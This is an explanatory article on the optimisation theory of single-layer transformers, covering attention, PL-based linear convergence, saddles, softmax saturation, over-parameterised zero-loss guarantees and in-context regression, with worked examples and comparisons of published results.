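# Convergence of gradient descent in single-layer transformers, and the suboptimal solutions that can trap it

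## What is a single-layer transformer, and what does convergence mean for it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by mixing information between its positions through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now standard for language, images and speech. The original encoder had six identical layers. A single-layer transformer has one attention layer, with or without a small network after it. It is the smallest model with attention, and mathematicians can in some cases follow its training exactly.

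Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. For a transformer, the loss is a non-convex function of the weights, so its surface can have several valleys, passes between them and long flat stretches, unlike the single bowl of a convex function. A method that only moves downhill may therefore end somewhere other than the lowest point. Researchers who study convergence try to determine where training ends up and how long it takes to get there. Known results hold for particular combinations of model, data and loss.

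### From tokens to an output

The input to a transformer is a list of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector. Vaswani and colleagues learned these vectors during training and gave each one 512 entries. They also added a positional encoding, a second vector that marks the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for token order. Theory papers usually begin after this step, with a matrix X that has D columns and one row for each of the n tokens.

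The attention layer has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Multiplying X by them gives every token a query, a key and a value. The output of the layer is

softmax( XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ / √d ) XW_V

and the formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The product XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ is an n-by-n table of scores, in which entry (i, j) is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. The layer divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides it by the sum of its row, so that each row becomes n positive weights adding up to 1. The new vector for token i is then the average of all the value vectors under the weights in row i. So W_Q and W_K, the key–query weights, decide how much each token attends to each other token, and W_V, the value weights, decides what an attended token contributes.

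One such computation is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and with vectors of length 64, then placed the results side by side and multiplied them by an output matrix W_O. A feed-forward network followed attention. It applied two linear maps to each position separately, with a function between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention and the feed-forward network each had a residual connection, which adds the input to the output, followed by a normalisation step.

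Papers differ in how much of this they keep in a "single-layer transformer". Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers*, train the query, key and value matrices of several heads, hold the output matrix fixed, and leave out normalisation and the feed-forward network. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) uses the term for one head with a feed-forward network and residual connections. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, use a model in which each head feeds a single neuron and a final linear layer adds up the neurons' outputs. Some papers also count that last layer and call the model "two-layer".

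### What theorists simplify

The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so many papers train that product as one merged matrix. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, do this. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, fix the key matrix to the identity instead and point out that this is only a change of variables, which leaves the functions the layer can express unchanged. (With d smaller than D there is a small difference, because the product of two thin matrices has rank at most d and a merged matrix has no such limit.)

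Merging two matrices into their product changes the path training takes. By the chain rule, the gradient for one factor is the gradient for the product multiplied by the other factor, so when one factor is small, the other learns slowly. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, showed that from a balanced start, training two separate factors closely resembles training the merged matrix with a learning rate that rises over time. They trained merged and separate versions on an artificial next-token task until the loss was at most 0.001. All versions predicted well, but the one that kept every matrix separate often put little attention on the informative tokens.

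The stationary points differ too. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found two in the merged form of their model and exponentially many in the form with separate key and query matrices. In the separate form, the loss falls in stages as training passes from one saddle to the next. A proof that a merged model has no suboptimal points that can trap training is therefore weak evidence about the model people actually train.

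A more drastic step is to remove the softmax. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied linear attention of the form

E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / ρ

where the columns of E are the tokens, W_PV and W_KQ are merged matrices and ρ is a normalising constant. The output is now a polynomial in the weights. They proved that training from a suitable random start reaches a global minimum even though the loss is not convex. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends the substitution on linear regression tasks, where one linear head matches or beats two softmax heads, and cites evidence that linear attention reproduces several training quirks of full transformers. The defence is reasonable for those tasks. But linear attention has no softmax to saturate, so it cannot exhibit the failure in the two-token example below. Arda and colleagues list two other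 ways around the difficulty: replacing the softmax by a simple function of each score, and taking the network to infinite width under a scaling that makes all attention weights equal, which turns attention into a plain average.

A single row of attention is enough when a whole sequence has one label. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) therefore runs gradient descent on one trainable query vector, while Arda and colleagues fix the query and train the merged matrix that multiplies it.

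Other papers freeze the value weights. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) sets the value matrix to the identity, merges the keys and queries, and drops the softmax. Freezing the value weights isolates the part of training that decides where attention goes, but it also removes the easy part, because the output depends linearly on the value weights and depends on the key and query weights only through the softmax. Amazon Science's *Understanding the training dynamics of transformers* (2024), a plain-language account of the work by Song and colleagues, uses this difference to explain why convergence depends mainly on the value matrix.

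### Gradient descent and the points where it can stop

Write f(x) for the loss at weights x. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

with a step size η, also called the learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dx/dt = −∇f(x). Along it the loss can never rise, which makes proofs easier, and a result for gradient flow needs a further argument before it covers real steps of finite size.

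Both procedures can stop only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) defines a stationary point as a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, a local maximum if no nearby point has a higher loss, and a saddle if every neighbourhood contains both higher and lower points. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. Theorists call a local minimum spurious if a lower loss exists elsewhere.

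Lee and colleagues illustrate the definitions with f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². Its gradient is zero at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The last two are minima with loss −¼. The origin is a saddle with loss 0, since f rises from it along x and falls along y. Gradient descent converges to the saddle if it starts with y exactly 0, but a random start lies on that line with probability zero. More generally, they prove that on any smooth loss, gradient descent with a random start and a small enough step size has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, which is a saddle where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

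The theorem puts no limit on how long the escape takes. Near the origin of the example, each step multiplies y by 1 + η. With η = 0.1 and a start at y = 10⁻⁶, y takes about 145 steps to grow to order 1, and the loss barely changes for most of that time. Attention layers show the same pattern. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports that when the initial weights have size ε, training stays near a saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ε) and then leaves abruptly. During the first stage of that model, the query and key matrices stay at about their initial size because the leading term in their equations of motion is zero at the origin. The theorem of Lee and colleagues also does not rule out convergence to spurious local minima, or to flat saddles with no direction of strictly downward curvature.

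### Rates and the PL inequality

Gradient descent converges at a linear rate if the error, here the loss minus its lowest value, shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The rate is called linear because such an error follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, although the decay itself is exponential. A sublinear rate is slower than any linear rate. For example, the error after k steps may be proportional to 1/k or 1/√k. The difference is large in practice, as these step counts show for an error that starts at 1.

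| Error after k steps | Steps to reach 0.001 | Steps to reach 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ (linear) | 66 | 132 |
| 1/k (sublinear) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√k (sublinear) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Convexity alone gives gradient descent only a sublinear guarantee. The condition that appears most often in proofs of linear rates is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz or PL inequality, which Boris Polyak published in 1963 and which does not require convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, state it as

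½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ (f(x) − f_min) for every x,

where f_min is the lowest loss and μ is some positive constant. In words, the slope has to be steep wherever the loss is still far above its minimum.

The linear rate follows in a few lines. Suppose the gradient changes no faster than L times the distance moved. Then

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Take a gradient step of size 1/L, so that y − x = −∇f(x)/L. The second term on the right becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the third becomes ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which leaves

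f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L).

By the PL inequality, ‖∇f(xₖ)‖² is at least 2μ(f(xₖ) − f_min). Substituting this and subtracting f_min from both sides gives

f(xₖ₊₁) − f_min ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(xₖ) − f_min),

and after k steps the error is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times what it was at the start.

The inequality also implies that every stationary point is a global minimum, because its left side is zero there and f(x) must then equal f_min. Karimi and colleagues give x² + 3 sin²x as a non-convex function that satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Since L is 8 for this function, the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/256 per step. This bound is pessimistic, but it holds from any starting point.

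Squared loss on a linear model always satisfies the PL inequality, and an attention layer with fixed attention weights is linear in its value weights. When the key–query weights are trained too, the inequality is unlikely to hold everywhere, because neural networks typically have stationary points where the loss is above its minimum. Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss therefore tend to establish the inequality in a region around the starting weights, then show that the weights stay in that region throughout training. In the extreme case, called lazy training, the weights hardly move.

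Lee and colleagues use a more general version, in which the size of the gradient near a minimum is at least a constant times the error raised to the power a. PL is the case a = ½. For a between ½ and 1, they obtain only a sublinear bound, in which the distance to the minimum after k steps shrinks like 1/k raised to the power (1 − a)/(2a − 1). The function y⁴ has a = ¾, so gradient descent approaches its flat minimum at the rate 1/√k.

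### Saturation in a two-token example

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with values 1 and 0, and let z be the first token's score minus the second's. The softmax gives the first token the weight σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is also the head's output. The slope of the output with respect to z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 0 the tokens have equal weight and the slope is 0.25. At z = 10 the first token has 99.995 per cent of the weight and the slope is about 0.000045. A gradient passing back through the softmax to the key–query weights is therefore more than 5,000 times smaller at z = 10 than at z = 0, an effect called softmax saturation.

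Now suppose the correct output is ½, with loss ½(σ(z) − ½)². The lowest loss is 0, at z = 0, and there is no other stationary point. Gradient flow that starts at z = 3 reaches z = 1 in about 57 units of time. Starting from z = 10, it takes about 44,000 units, and in the first 1,000 of them the loss falls from 0.125 by only about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so on a plot of the loss the run would appear to have converged.

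The example also shows why the softmax makes the PL inequality hard to satisfy. Half the squared gradient divided by the excess loss equals [σ(z)(1 − σ(z))]², which is 0.0625 at z = 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 10. This ratio approaches zero as z grows, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality for all z. If z stays between −3 and 3, however, the inequality holds with μ = 0.002, and a linear rate follows.

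With more tokens, a covariance matrix replaces σ(1 − σ). Arda and colleagues show that the gradient for the merged matrix contains the covariance matrix of the token vectors, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. This covariance is zero when all the weight is on one token. The gradient then vanishes even at the position with the highest score, because that token's own term is its weight times one minus its weight. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes the gradient as vanishing at every position except that one, which contradicts the formula.

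Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by √d because they suspected this problem. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product of length d has variance d. For d = 64, the difference between two undivided scores then has a standard deviation of about 11, so a typical pair of tokens would be saturated before training starts. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces this to 1.4, but the weights can still grow later. With finite weights the slope is never exactly zero, so experimenters have to choose a threshold for saturation. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* counts attention as saturated once the selected tokens have an average weight of at least 1 − 10⁻⁵.

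### Three questions behind one word

A paper's claim of convergence may mean that the loss stops falling, that it stops at its lowest possible value, or that the trained model works on new data.

It is easy to prove that gradient descent on a smooth loss with a suitable step size comes arbitrarily close to zero gradient, at least at some of its steps, however high the loss is there. The proof uses the inequality f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L), which does not need the PL condition. Summing it over k steps shows that the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f_min)/k. Even this is hard to confirm in an experiment, because a flat loss curve can also come from a saddle that training has yet to leave or from a saturated softmax.

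"Global convergence" usually means that the loss reaches its lowest value. "Global" describes the minimum and does not imply convergence from every starting point; many of the theorems hold only from certain ones. Barboni and colleagues, for example, prove a linear rate towards a global minimum on condition that the initial loss is already small. The lowest value also need not be zero. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a linear rate for a one-layer model whose training target is a step of ordinary gradient descent. The layer cannot reproduce that step exactly, so some loss always remains. In the regression problem of Goel and colleagues, random noise in the labels keeps the expected error of any model above zero.

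The answer to the third question depends on which loss the theorem is about. The training loss is the average over the available examples, and the population loss is the expected loss over the whole distribution they come from. Many proofs run gradient descent directly on the population loss. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) explains that this amounts to having infinitely many training examples, which is unrealistic but makes the analysis much simpler. Such a proof answers the second and third questions together, because the two losses are equal when there are infinitely many examples. Goel and colleagues instead analyze training on a finite number of examples. Their error bound for a specially designed variant of gradient descent has one term that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps and another that shrinks roughly as 1/n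 with the number n of training examples, so beyond some point only more data will help.

Even a global minimum of the population loss is guaranteed to be optimal only for the training distribution. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that their linear-attention model reaches such a minimum and then predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule on new regression problems from the training distribution. The same trained model failed when they changed the distribution of the inputs.

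## When must gradient descent reach zero training loss?

An over-parameterised model has enough weights to fit every training label exactly. Researchers have proved that gradient descent can bring the training loss of an over-parameterised transformer with one attention layer to zero at a linear rate, whatever the labels are, if the inputs are varied enough and training starts from suitable weights. The proofs generally rely on the output being linear in some of the weights, such as the value weights or those of a final output layer.

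### Fitting the labels with the value weights alone

Song and colleagues begin with the simplest case. Their dataset has N sequences of n tokens. Each token has a D-dimensional vector and a numerical label, so there are Nn labels in all. The model has H heads, and a fixed matrix W_O turns their outputs into one number per token. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose the query and key weights are frozen too, so that only the value weights train. Each head then computes, for every token, a weighted average of the token vectors in its sequence, with weights that never change. Put a token's H averages side by side to form a row of HD numbers, and stack the rows for all tokens of all sequences. The result is a matrix B with Nn rows and HD columns, and the predictions for the whole dataset are

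B W_V W_O

where W_V holds the heads' value matrices in blocks along its diagonal. Since B is constant, training W_V is ordinary least-squares regression with B as the table of features.

Theorem 1 of Song and colleagues requires B to have full row rank, which means that no row is a combination of the others. After t steps of size η, the loss f then satisfies

f_t ≤ (1 − ηα)ᵗ f₀, with α = ‖W_O‖² λ_B²,

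where λ_B is the smallest singular value of B. Full row rank is the same as λ_B > 0, and it guarantees that ‖Bᵀr‖ ≥ λ_B‖r‖ for every vector r.

For one head the proof is short. Let r = B W_V W_O − y be the vector of errors, so that f = ½‖r‖². By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W_V is Bᵀr W_Oᵀ. This is a column times a row, so its squared size is ‖Bᵀr‖²‖W_O‖². Therefore

½‖∇f‖² = ½‖Bᵀr‖²‖W_O‖² ≥ ½λ_B²‖W_O‖²‖r‖² = αf.

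This is the PL inequality with constant α and a lowest loss of zero, and it holds for every W_V. The gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L is ‖W_O‖² times the square of B's largest singular value. Any step size up to 1/L gives the stated rate. At η = 1/L, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 minus the squared ratio of B's smallest singular value to its largest. Training can still be slow at this linear rate. If the ratio is 1/100, the factor is 0.9999, and the bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in loss only after about 69,000 steps.

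The published α is too large for a model with several heads, because the paper's gradient formula includes the off-diagonal blocks of W_V, which are fixed at zero. Excluding these blocks means replacing ‖W_O‖² in α with the smallest squared norm among the heads' slices of W_O. If there are eight slices of equal norm, α becomes eight times smaller. The loss still converges to zero as long as no slice is zero.

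Even if B lacked full row rank, gradient descent on the value weights would still converge at a linear rate, but only to the best least-squares fit, which may have nonzero error. Full row rank ensures that the best fit has zero error for every y. Neither the condition nor α depends on the labels, so the theorem also covers random labels, and the zero loss it guarantees may reflect only memorisation.

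### How large the model has to be

A matrix with HD columns has rank at most HD, so B can have full row rank only if

HD ≥ Nn.

With 8 heads and 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens each, B has 100,000 rows, so D must be at least 100,000/8 = 12,500. The original transformer's dimensions give 8 × 512 = 4,096 columns, enough for 40 such sequences. The requirement grows in proportion to the data, so twice as many sequences need twice the embedding dimension or twice as many heads. Song and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this leaves a gap between the theorem and real models.

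Sufficient size does not guarantee that B has full row rank. For a single head, Song and colleagues argue that B has full row rank with probability one if every sequence's attention matrix is invertible, the token vectors have independent Gaussian entries and D is large enough. But if the query and key weights start at zero, every attention weight equals 1/n, all n rows for a sequence are the same average, and B has at most N independent rows however large D and H are. A second head that starts with the same query and key weights as the first also adds no rank, because its columns in B are copies of the first head's.

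Repeated tokens are a more common obstacle. In "the dog saw the cat", the first and fourth tokens are the same word. Without position information they have the same vector, so they have the same query and the same score against each key. The softmax then gives them the same attention weights in every head, which makes their rows of B equal. So λ_B = 0, whatever the model's size or initialization.

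If the two tokens have different labels, the model cannot reach zero loss. If the labels are 0 and 1, for example, the model must give both tokens the same output p, so the loss ½(p² + (1 − p)²) is at least ¼. If the labels agree, the model may still fit them, but the theorem gives no guarantee when α = 0. Ordinary text often repeats common words, so most passages of appreciable length violate the condition. Positional encodings remove this obstacle. The same word in two different sequences usually causes no problem, because its rows average over different tokens.

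### Training all the weights at once

Once the query and key weights train as well, B changes during training and could lose its rank. Theorem 2 of Song and colleagues guarantees a linear rate in this case too, if λ_B > 0 at the start and the starting weights satisfy

[ n²√(NH) ‖X‖⁵ · Σ(q_h² + k_h²) · v ] / [ ‖W_O‖ λ_B² · min(q_h, k_h, λ_B) ] × ‖r₀‖ ≤ 1/54.

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all token entries in the dataset, and r₀ is the vector of initial errors. The numbers q_h, k_h and v are the largest singular values of the initial query, key and value matrices, and the sum is over the heads.

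The condition comes from an induction argument adapted from Nguyen and Mondelli's work on networks with one wide layer. The induction hypothesis is that the loss has shrunk by a factor of 1 − ημ at every step so far.

1. The gradient for the query and key weights is at most some constant C times the size of the errors. Since the errors shrink geometrically, so does this bound.
2. Adding up the steps, the weights travel a total distance of at most 2C‖r₀‖/μ, however long training lasts.
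3. The starting condition makes this distance so short that the smallest singular value of B never drops below λ_B/2.
4. The gradient for the value weights is then large enough by itself to shrink the loss by the same factor at the next step.

Halving λ_B divides its square by four, so the proof gives μ = ¼‖W_O‖²λ_B², a quarter of the constant in the theorem as printed.

Song and colleagues offer two ways to meet the condition. One is to start with small errors, which means starting close to a solution. The other is to make W_O large and the value weights small. With a large W_O, a slight change in the value weights moves the predictions a long way, so the model fits the labels before its attention has had time to change much. Small value weights keep the large W_O from inflating the initial errors. (Setting them to zero does not satisfy the condition for free, because the proof replaces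 v by a quantity that is never below ⅔.)

Either way, the result is a form of lazy training. Step 4 drops the query and key gradients and counts only the loss reduction from training the value weights, so the theorem would hold even if attention learned nothing useful. When only the query weights are trained, as in Theorem 3 of the same paper, a comparable starting condition no longer guarantees zero loss with softmax attention.

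The condition is also extremely strict. For the 1,000 sequences above, with token vectors of length 1 and eight heads, ‖X‖ is about 316 and n²√(NH)‖X‖⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁸. If every other factor were 1, ‖W_O‖ would have to be about 1.5 × 10²⁰. The appendix states the condition with ‖X‖⁶ instead of ‖X‖⁵, which would add another factor of 316. These are worst-case bounds, and training may well succeed when the condition isn't met, but the theorem cannot explain why a transformer of ordinary size and scale fits its data.

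Song and colleagues also state a corollary for models with further layers after attention, provided the layers do not get wider. As written, those layers are plain matrix products with no activation function between them, so the corollary does not cover a standard feed-forward network.

### An encoder with one label per sequence

Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, analysed a model closer to a working one. A single softmax attention head feeds a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An average over all tokens follows, and a linear output layer produces one number for the whole sequence. The query, key, value and output weights all train under squared loss. (The matrix of the ReLU layer is the identity, on the reasoning that the value matrix can absorb it.)

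With one label per sequence, there are only N labels to fit for N sequences. Let d be the model's width, which is the length of each query, key and value vector, and let F be the N-by-d matrix whose rows are the sequences' averaged hidden vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that each gradient descent step of size γ multiplies the loss by at most 1 − γa²/2, where a is the smallest singular value of F at the start. The proof has the same structure as that of Theorem 2 of Song and colleagues, with F replacing B and the output layer replacing the value weights. It requires d to be at least N, so that F can have full row rank, and a to be large compared with the initial loss and the initial weights.

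With random starting weights, meeting that last requirement takes a much larger width. Wu and colleagues compare three initialisation schemes, all with Gaussian entries. LeCun initialisation gives the query, key and value entries variance 1/D, and He initialisation gives them variance 2/D. The third scheme, in the style of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), gives them variance 1 and divides the hidden layer by √d. The NTK describes how a linearised network trains. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the following widths suffice.

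| Division of the attention scores | Initialisation | Sufficient width d | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by √d | LeCun or He | N³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| by d | LeCun or He | N² | 1,000,000 |
| by d | NTK | N | 1,000 |

The theorem for division by √d has N³ rather than N², although the abstract states that "quadratic overparameterization" is enough and Arda and colleagues repeat this for that scaling.

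Dividing by d allows smaller widths, but that does not make it the better choice. Raw scores grow only like √d, so dividing them by d sends them to zero as the model gets wider, and attention becomes a plain average over the tokens. The proof is easier because the part of the model that made it hard has almost disappeared, and Wu and colleagues do not recommend this scaling.

They compared division by d with division by √d on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by training a one-layer, one-head vision transformer for 50 passes through the data at widths of 16, 1,024 and 16,384. At width 16 the two scalings performed alike. Division by d was slower at 1,024 and extremely slow at 16,384, where it makes the scores 128 times smaller than division by √d. With division by √d, the attention pattern changed a great deal during training, which a purely lazy account would not predict.

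The lower bound on a is larger under LeCun and He initialisation than under NTK initialisation, which implies faster convergence at the same step size. Experiments on synthetic data matched this prediction. NTK initialisation permits larger steps, however, which offsets part of the difference.

The theorems also require the tokens of each sequence to be linearly independent, so D must be at least n and no token may repeat. Wu and colleagues suggest that positional embeddings solve the problem of repeated tokens. Different sequences must also be dissimilar, meaning that their matrices XᵀX rarely have a large inner product. Large inner products were rare among 100 sentences from a collection of film reviews.

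Whether the guarantee applies can depend on how the user arranges the input. A vector of 100 numbers can enter the model as one token with 100 entries or as 100 tokens with one entry each. Under division by d, Wu and colleagues prove convergence for the single long token, but their conditions do not hold for the 100 short ones. In the experiment, the first arrangement trained about as well as an ordinary two-layer network, and the second did not converge. The second arrangement fails because F again lacks rank. When attention is close to uniform, the 100 tokens reduce to their average, and ReLU units without a bias term, applied to that single number, can produce at most two independent columns in F, however wide the model is.

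The required widths are probably far larger than necessary. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues divided the scores by √d and trained their model on 100 random sequences with random labels, which it could only memorise. The model converged at a linear rate at widths of 100, 1,000 and 4,000, all far below N³, which is a million here. It failed only at width 10.

### What later work has relaxed

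Researchers have since extended these guarantees to other architectures and relaxed some of the requirements. For instance, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* proves in its first corollary that, when the layer has residual connections, the weights as well as the loss approach a global minimum at a linear rate.

Arda and colleagues made the largest reduction in width. Their number of heads m needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of sequences. Leaving out factors that depend on the token dimension and on log m, the training loss after t steps is at most of the order of

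1/√t + √(log N / m) + 1/√m.

The first term measures how far optimisation has progressed, the second how well m random heads can represent the target, and the third how far the model departs from its linearisation.

The logarithm is possible because the theorem assumes that the labels come from a function that the infinitely wide, linearised model can represent with bounded coefficients, rather than being arbitrary. A random set of m heads then approximates this function at any one input with an error of about 1/√m, and the chance of a much larger error falls so quickly that controlling the error at all N inputs at once requires only an extra factor of log N. For labels outside this class, the bound gains a term equal to the largest gap between the labels and the best function in the class, which would generally be large for random labels.

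The theorem also does not guarantee zero loss at a fixed number of heads, because two of the three terms in its bound do not shrink with training. The third, the optimisation term, shrinks sublinearly in t. After every step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a small region around their starting values, so lazy training is enforced rather than derived. In exchange, the proof needs no full-rank condition, and the optimisation term does not depend on sequence length, because the covariance matrix in the attention gradient has size at most 1 when the token vectors have length at most 1, however many tokens there are.

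Arda and colleagues tested how training loss depends on width, using 5,000 sequences labeled by a function of the assumed kind. As the number of heads increased from 8 to 256, the lowest training loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m, as the bound predicts.

Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, extended the guarantee to a model with many layers, a ReLU network in each, and one output vector per token. The model's training loss decays exponentially in training time. The result requires the kernel at each layer to be positive definite, which holds if no two tokens have parallel attention outputs. A causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, helps meet this condition because the second "the" in a sentence averages over more text than the first. A sequence that opens with the same token twice would still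 violate the condition without position information.

This guarantee requires an enormous width. In the notation used above, the width must be at least of the order of N³n⁵e^(CD)/ω⁶, with further factors for the number of layers, the kernel and the probability of failure. Here ω scales down the output of each layer and has to be roughly 1/(Kn²D^2.5) for K layers. Substituting this turns n⁵ into n¹⁷. For 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, N³n¹⁷ alone is 10⁴³. With the other quantities held fixed, the required width grows like K⁴, because the width formula has K² in the denominator but ω⁻⁶ contributes K⁶ to the numerator. Yang's remark that deeper models can be narrower is based on the K² alone. Yang also describes the lazy regime as one in which the model "merely memorizes all data points".

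The finite-width guarantees compare as follows.

| Result | Size that suffices or is required | Loss after t steps | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Theorem 1 | HD ≥ Nn required | zero, linear rate | only the value weights train |
| Song and colleagues, Theorem 2 | HD ≥ Nn required | zero, linear rate | small initial error or very large W_O |
| Wu and colleagues, scores divided by √d | d of order N³ suffices | zero, linear rate | one label per sequence |
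| Arda and colleagues | m of order log N suffices for a fixed error | 1/√t, down to a level set by m | labels from a restricted class, projected steps |
| Yang | width of order N³n¹⁷ and more suffices | zero, exponential in training time | lazy training |

### Infinitely many heads

Another approach takes the number of heads to infinity and tracks the distribution of heads instead of individual weights. Barboni and colleagues apply it to transformers that are also infinitely deep. They point out that the scaling used in the proof by Wu and colleagues amounts to assuming a small initial loss. Barboni and colleagues keep this assumption but improve on the rank condition with an exact test of whether the attention kernel can distinguish the training inputs.

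Each sequence with tokens y₁, …, yₙ has a log-sum-exp function, which maps a query vector q to log Σ exp(q·yⱼ). Its gradient is the average of the tokens under the attention weights that q produces. Barboni and colleagues prove that the kernel is injective exactly when no combination of these functions, one for each sequence, reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one. Unless position information distinguishes them, two sequences with the same tokens in a different order violate it, because their functions are identical. The results do not depend on the length of the sequences.

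Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, remove the assumption of a small initial loss for a single softmax attention layer. They train the value weights and a merged key–query matrix by gradient flow, starting from a distribution of heads that covers the whole parameter space, such as a Gaussian. They prove that if the distribution of heads converges, its limit is a global minimum. The heads may move a long way, so this is not lazy training.

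The argument shows that the flow cannot converge to a distribution whose loss is above the minimum. If it did, then under some technical conditions on the model and the data, there would be a region of parameter space where a head's attention pattern would help reduce the remaining error. Petit and colleagues construct this region so that no head leaves it, and the initial distribution places some heads there. Because the output is linear in the value weights, the value weights of those heads would keep growing without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

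The theorem assumes that the flow converges, and it gives no convergence rate. It also covers classification with cross-entropy loss, but it does not apply if the model can classify a finite dataset perfectly. In that case, the cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound, so the flow has no minimum to converge to.

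## On which tasks does gradient descent provably learn the intended rule?

The guarantees for arbitrary labels don't show whether a model has learned a rule or memorised its data. To test this, theorists choose labels that follow a known rule and check whether the trained weights compute it. They usually run gradient descent on the population loss, so there is no fixed sample to memorise. Theorists have proved such results for regression and classification from examples in the prompt, for averaging tokens at fixed positions, and for comparing two letters of a string, but always with a heavily simplified model. Training speed depends largely on whether the best weights are finite.

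### Regression from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In the linear regression version, the prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a query x_q, and the model has to predict w·x_q. Every prompt has a new random w, so the model has to learn a method for making the prediction from the example pairs instead of memorizing a particular w.

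Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in 2023 that one layer of linear attention learns such a method. Write zᵢ for the vector xᵢ with yᵢ appended. The layer's prediction is

ŷ = bᵀ G A x_q, with G = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where b contains the value weights that affect the output and A the key–query weights that do. Training is gradient flow from small weights, with the blocks that would mix inputs and labels set to zero. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, note that the proof relies on the PL inequality, which gives exponential convergence. At the optimum, only the last entry of b is nonzero and the last row of A is zero. If Ā denotes the rest of A, with that entry of b absorbed into it, the prediction becomes

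ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ Ā x_q.

A linear model makes the same prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from w = 0. At that point, the gradient of the squared loss (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and Ā acts as a step size that may differ between directions.

One step is not enough to solve the regression. If the inputs and w have d independent standard Gaussian entries, the best Ā is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, and the expected squared error is d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With d = 5 and n = 20, the error is 1.15, compared with 5 for a model that always predicts zero. Ordinary least squares would recover w exactly from the same 20 examples. The trained model also fails when the input distribution changes, because Ā stays the same. If every test input doubles in size, G's input block becomes four times larger, so on long prompts the predictions are about four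 times too large.

Softmax attention learns a different method. In *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023), Huang, Cheng and Liang trained one softmax head on linear regression prompts whose inputs all came from a fixed set of mutually orthogonal vectors, called features. After training, the query attends almost entirely to examples with the same feature, so the layer outputs their label without using the linear relationship between inputs and labels.

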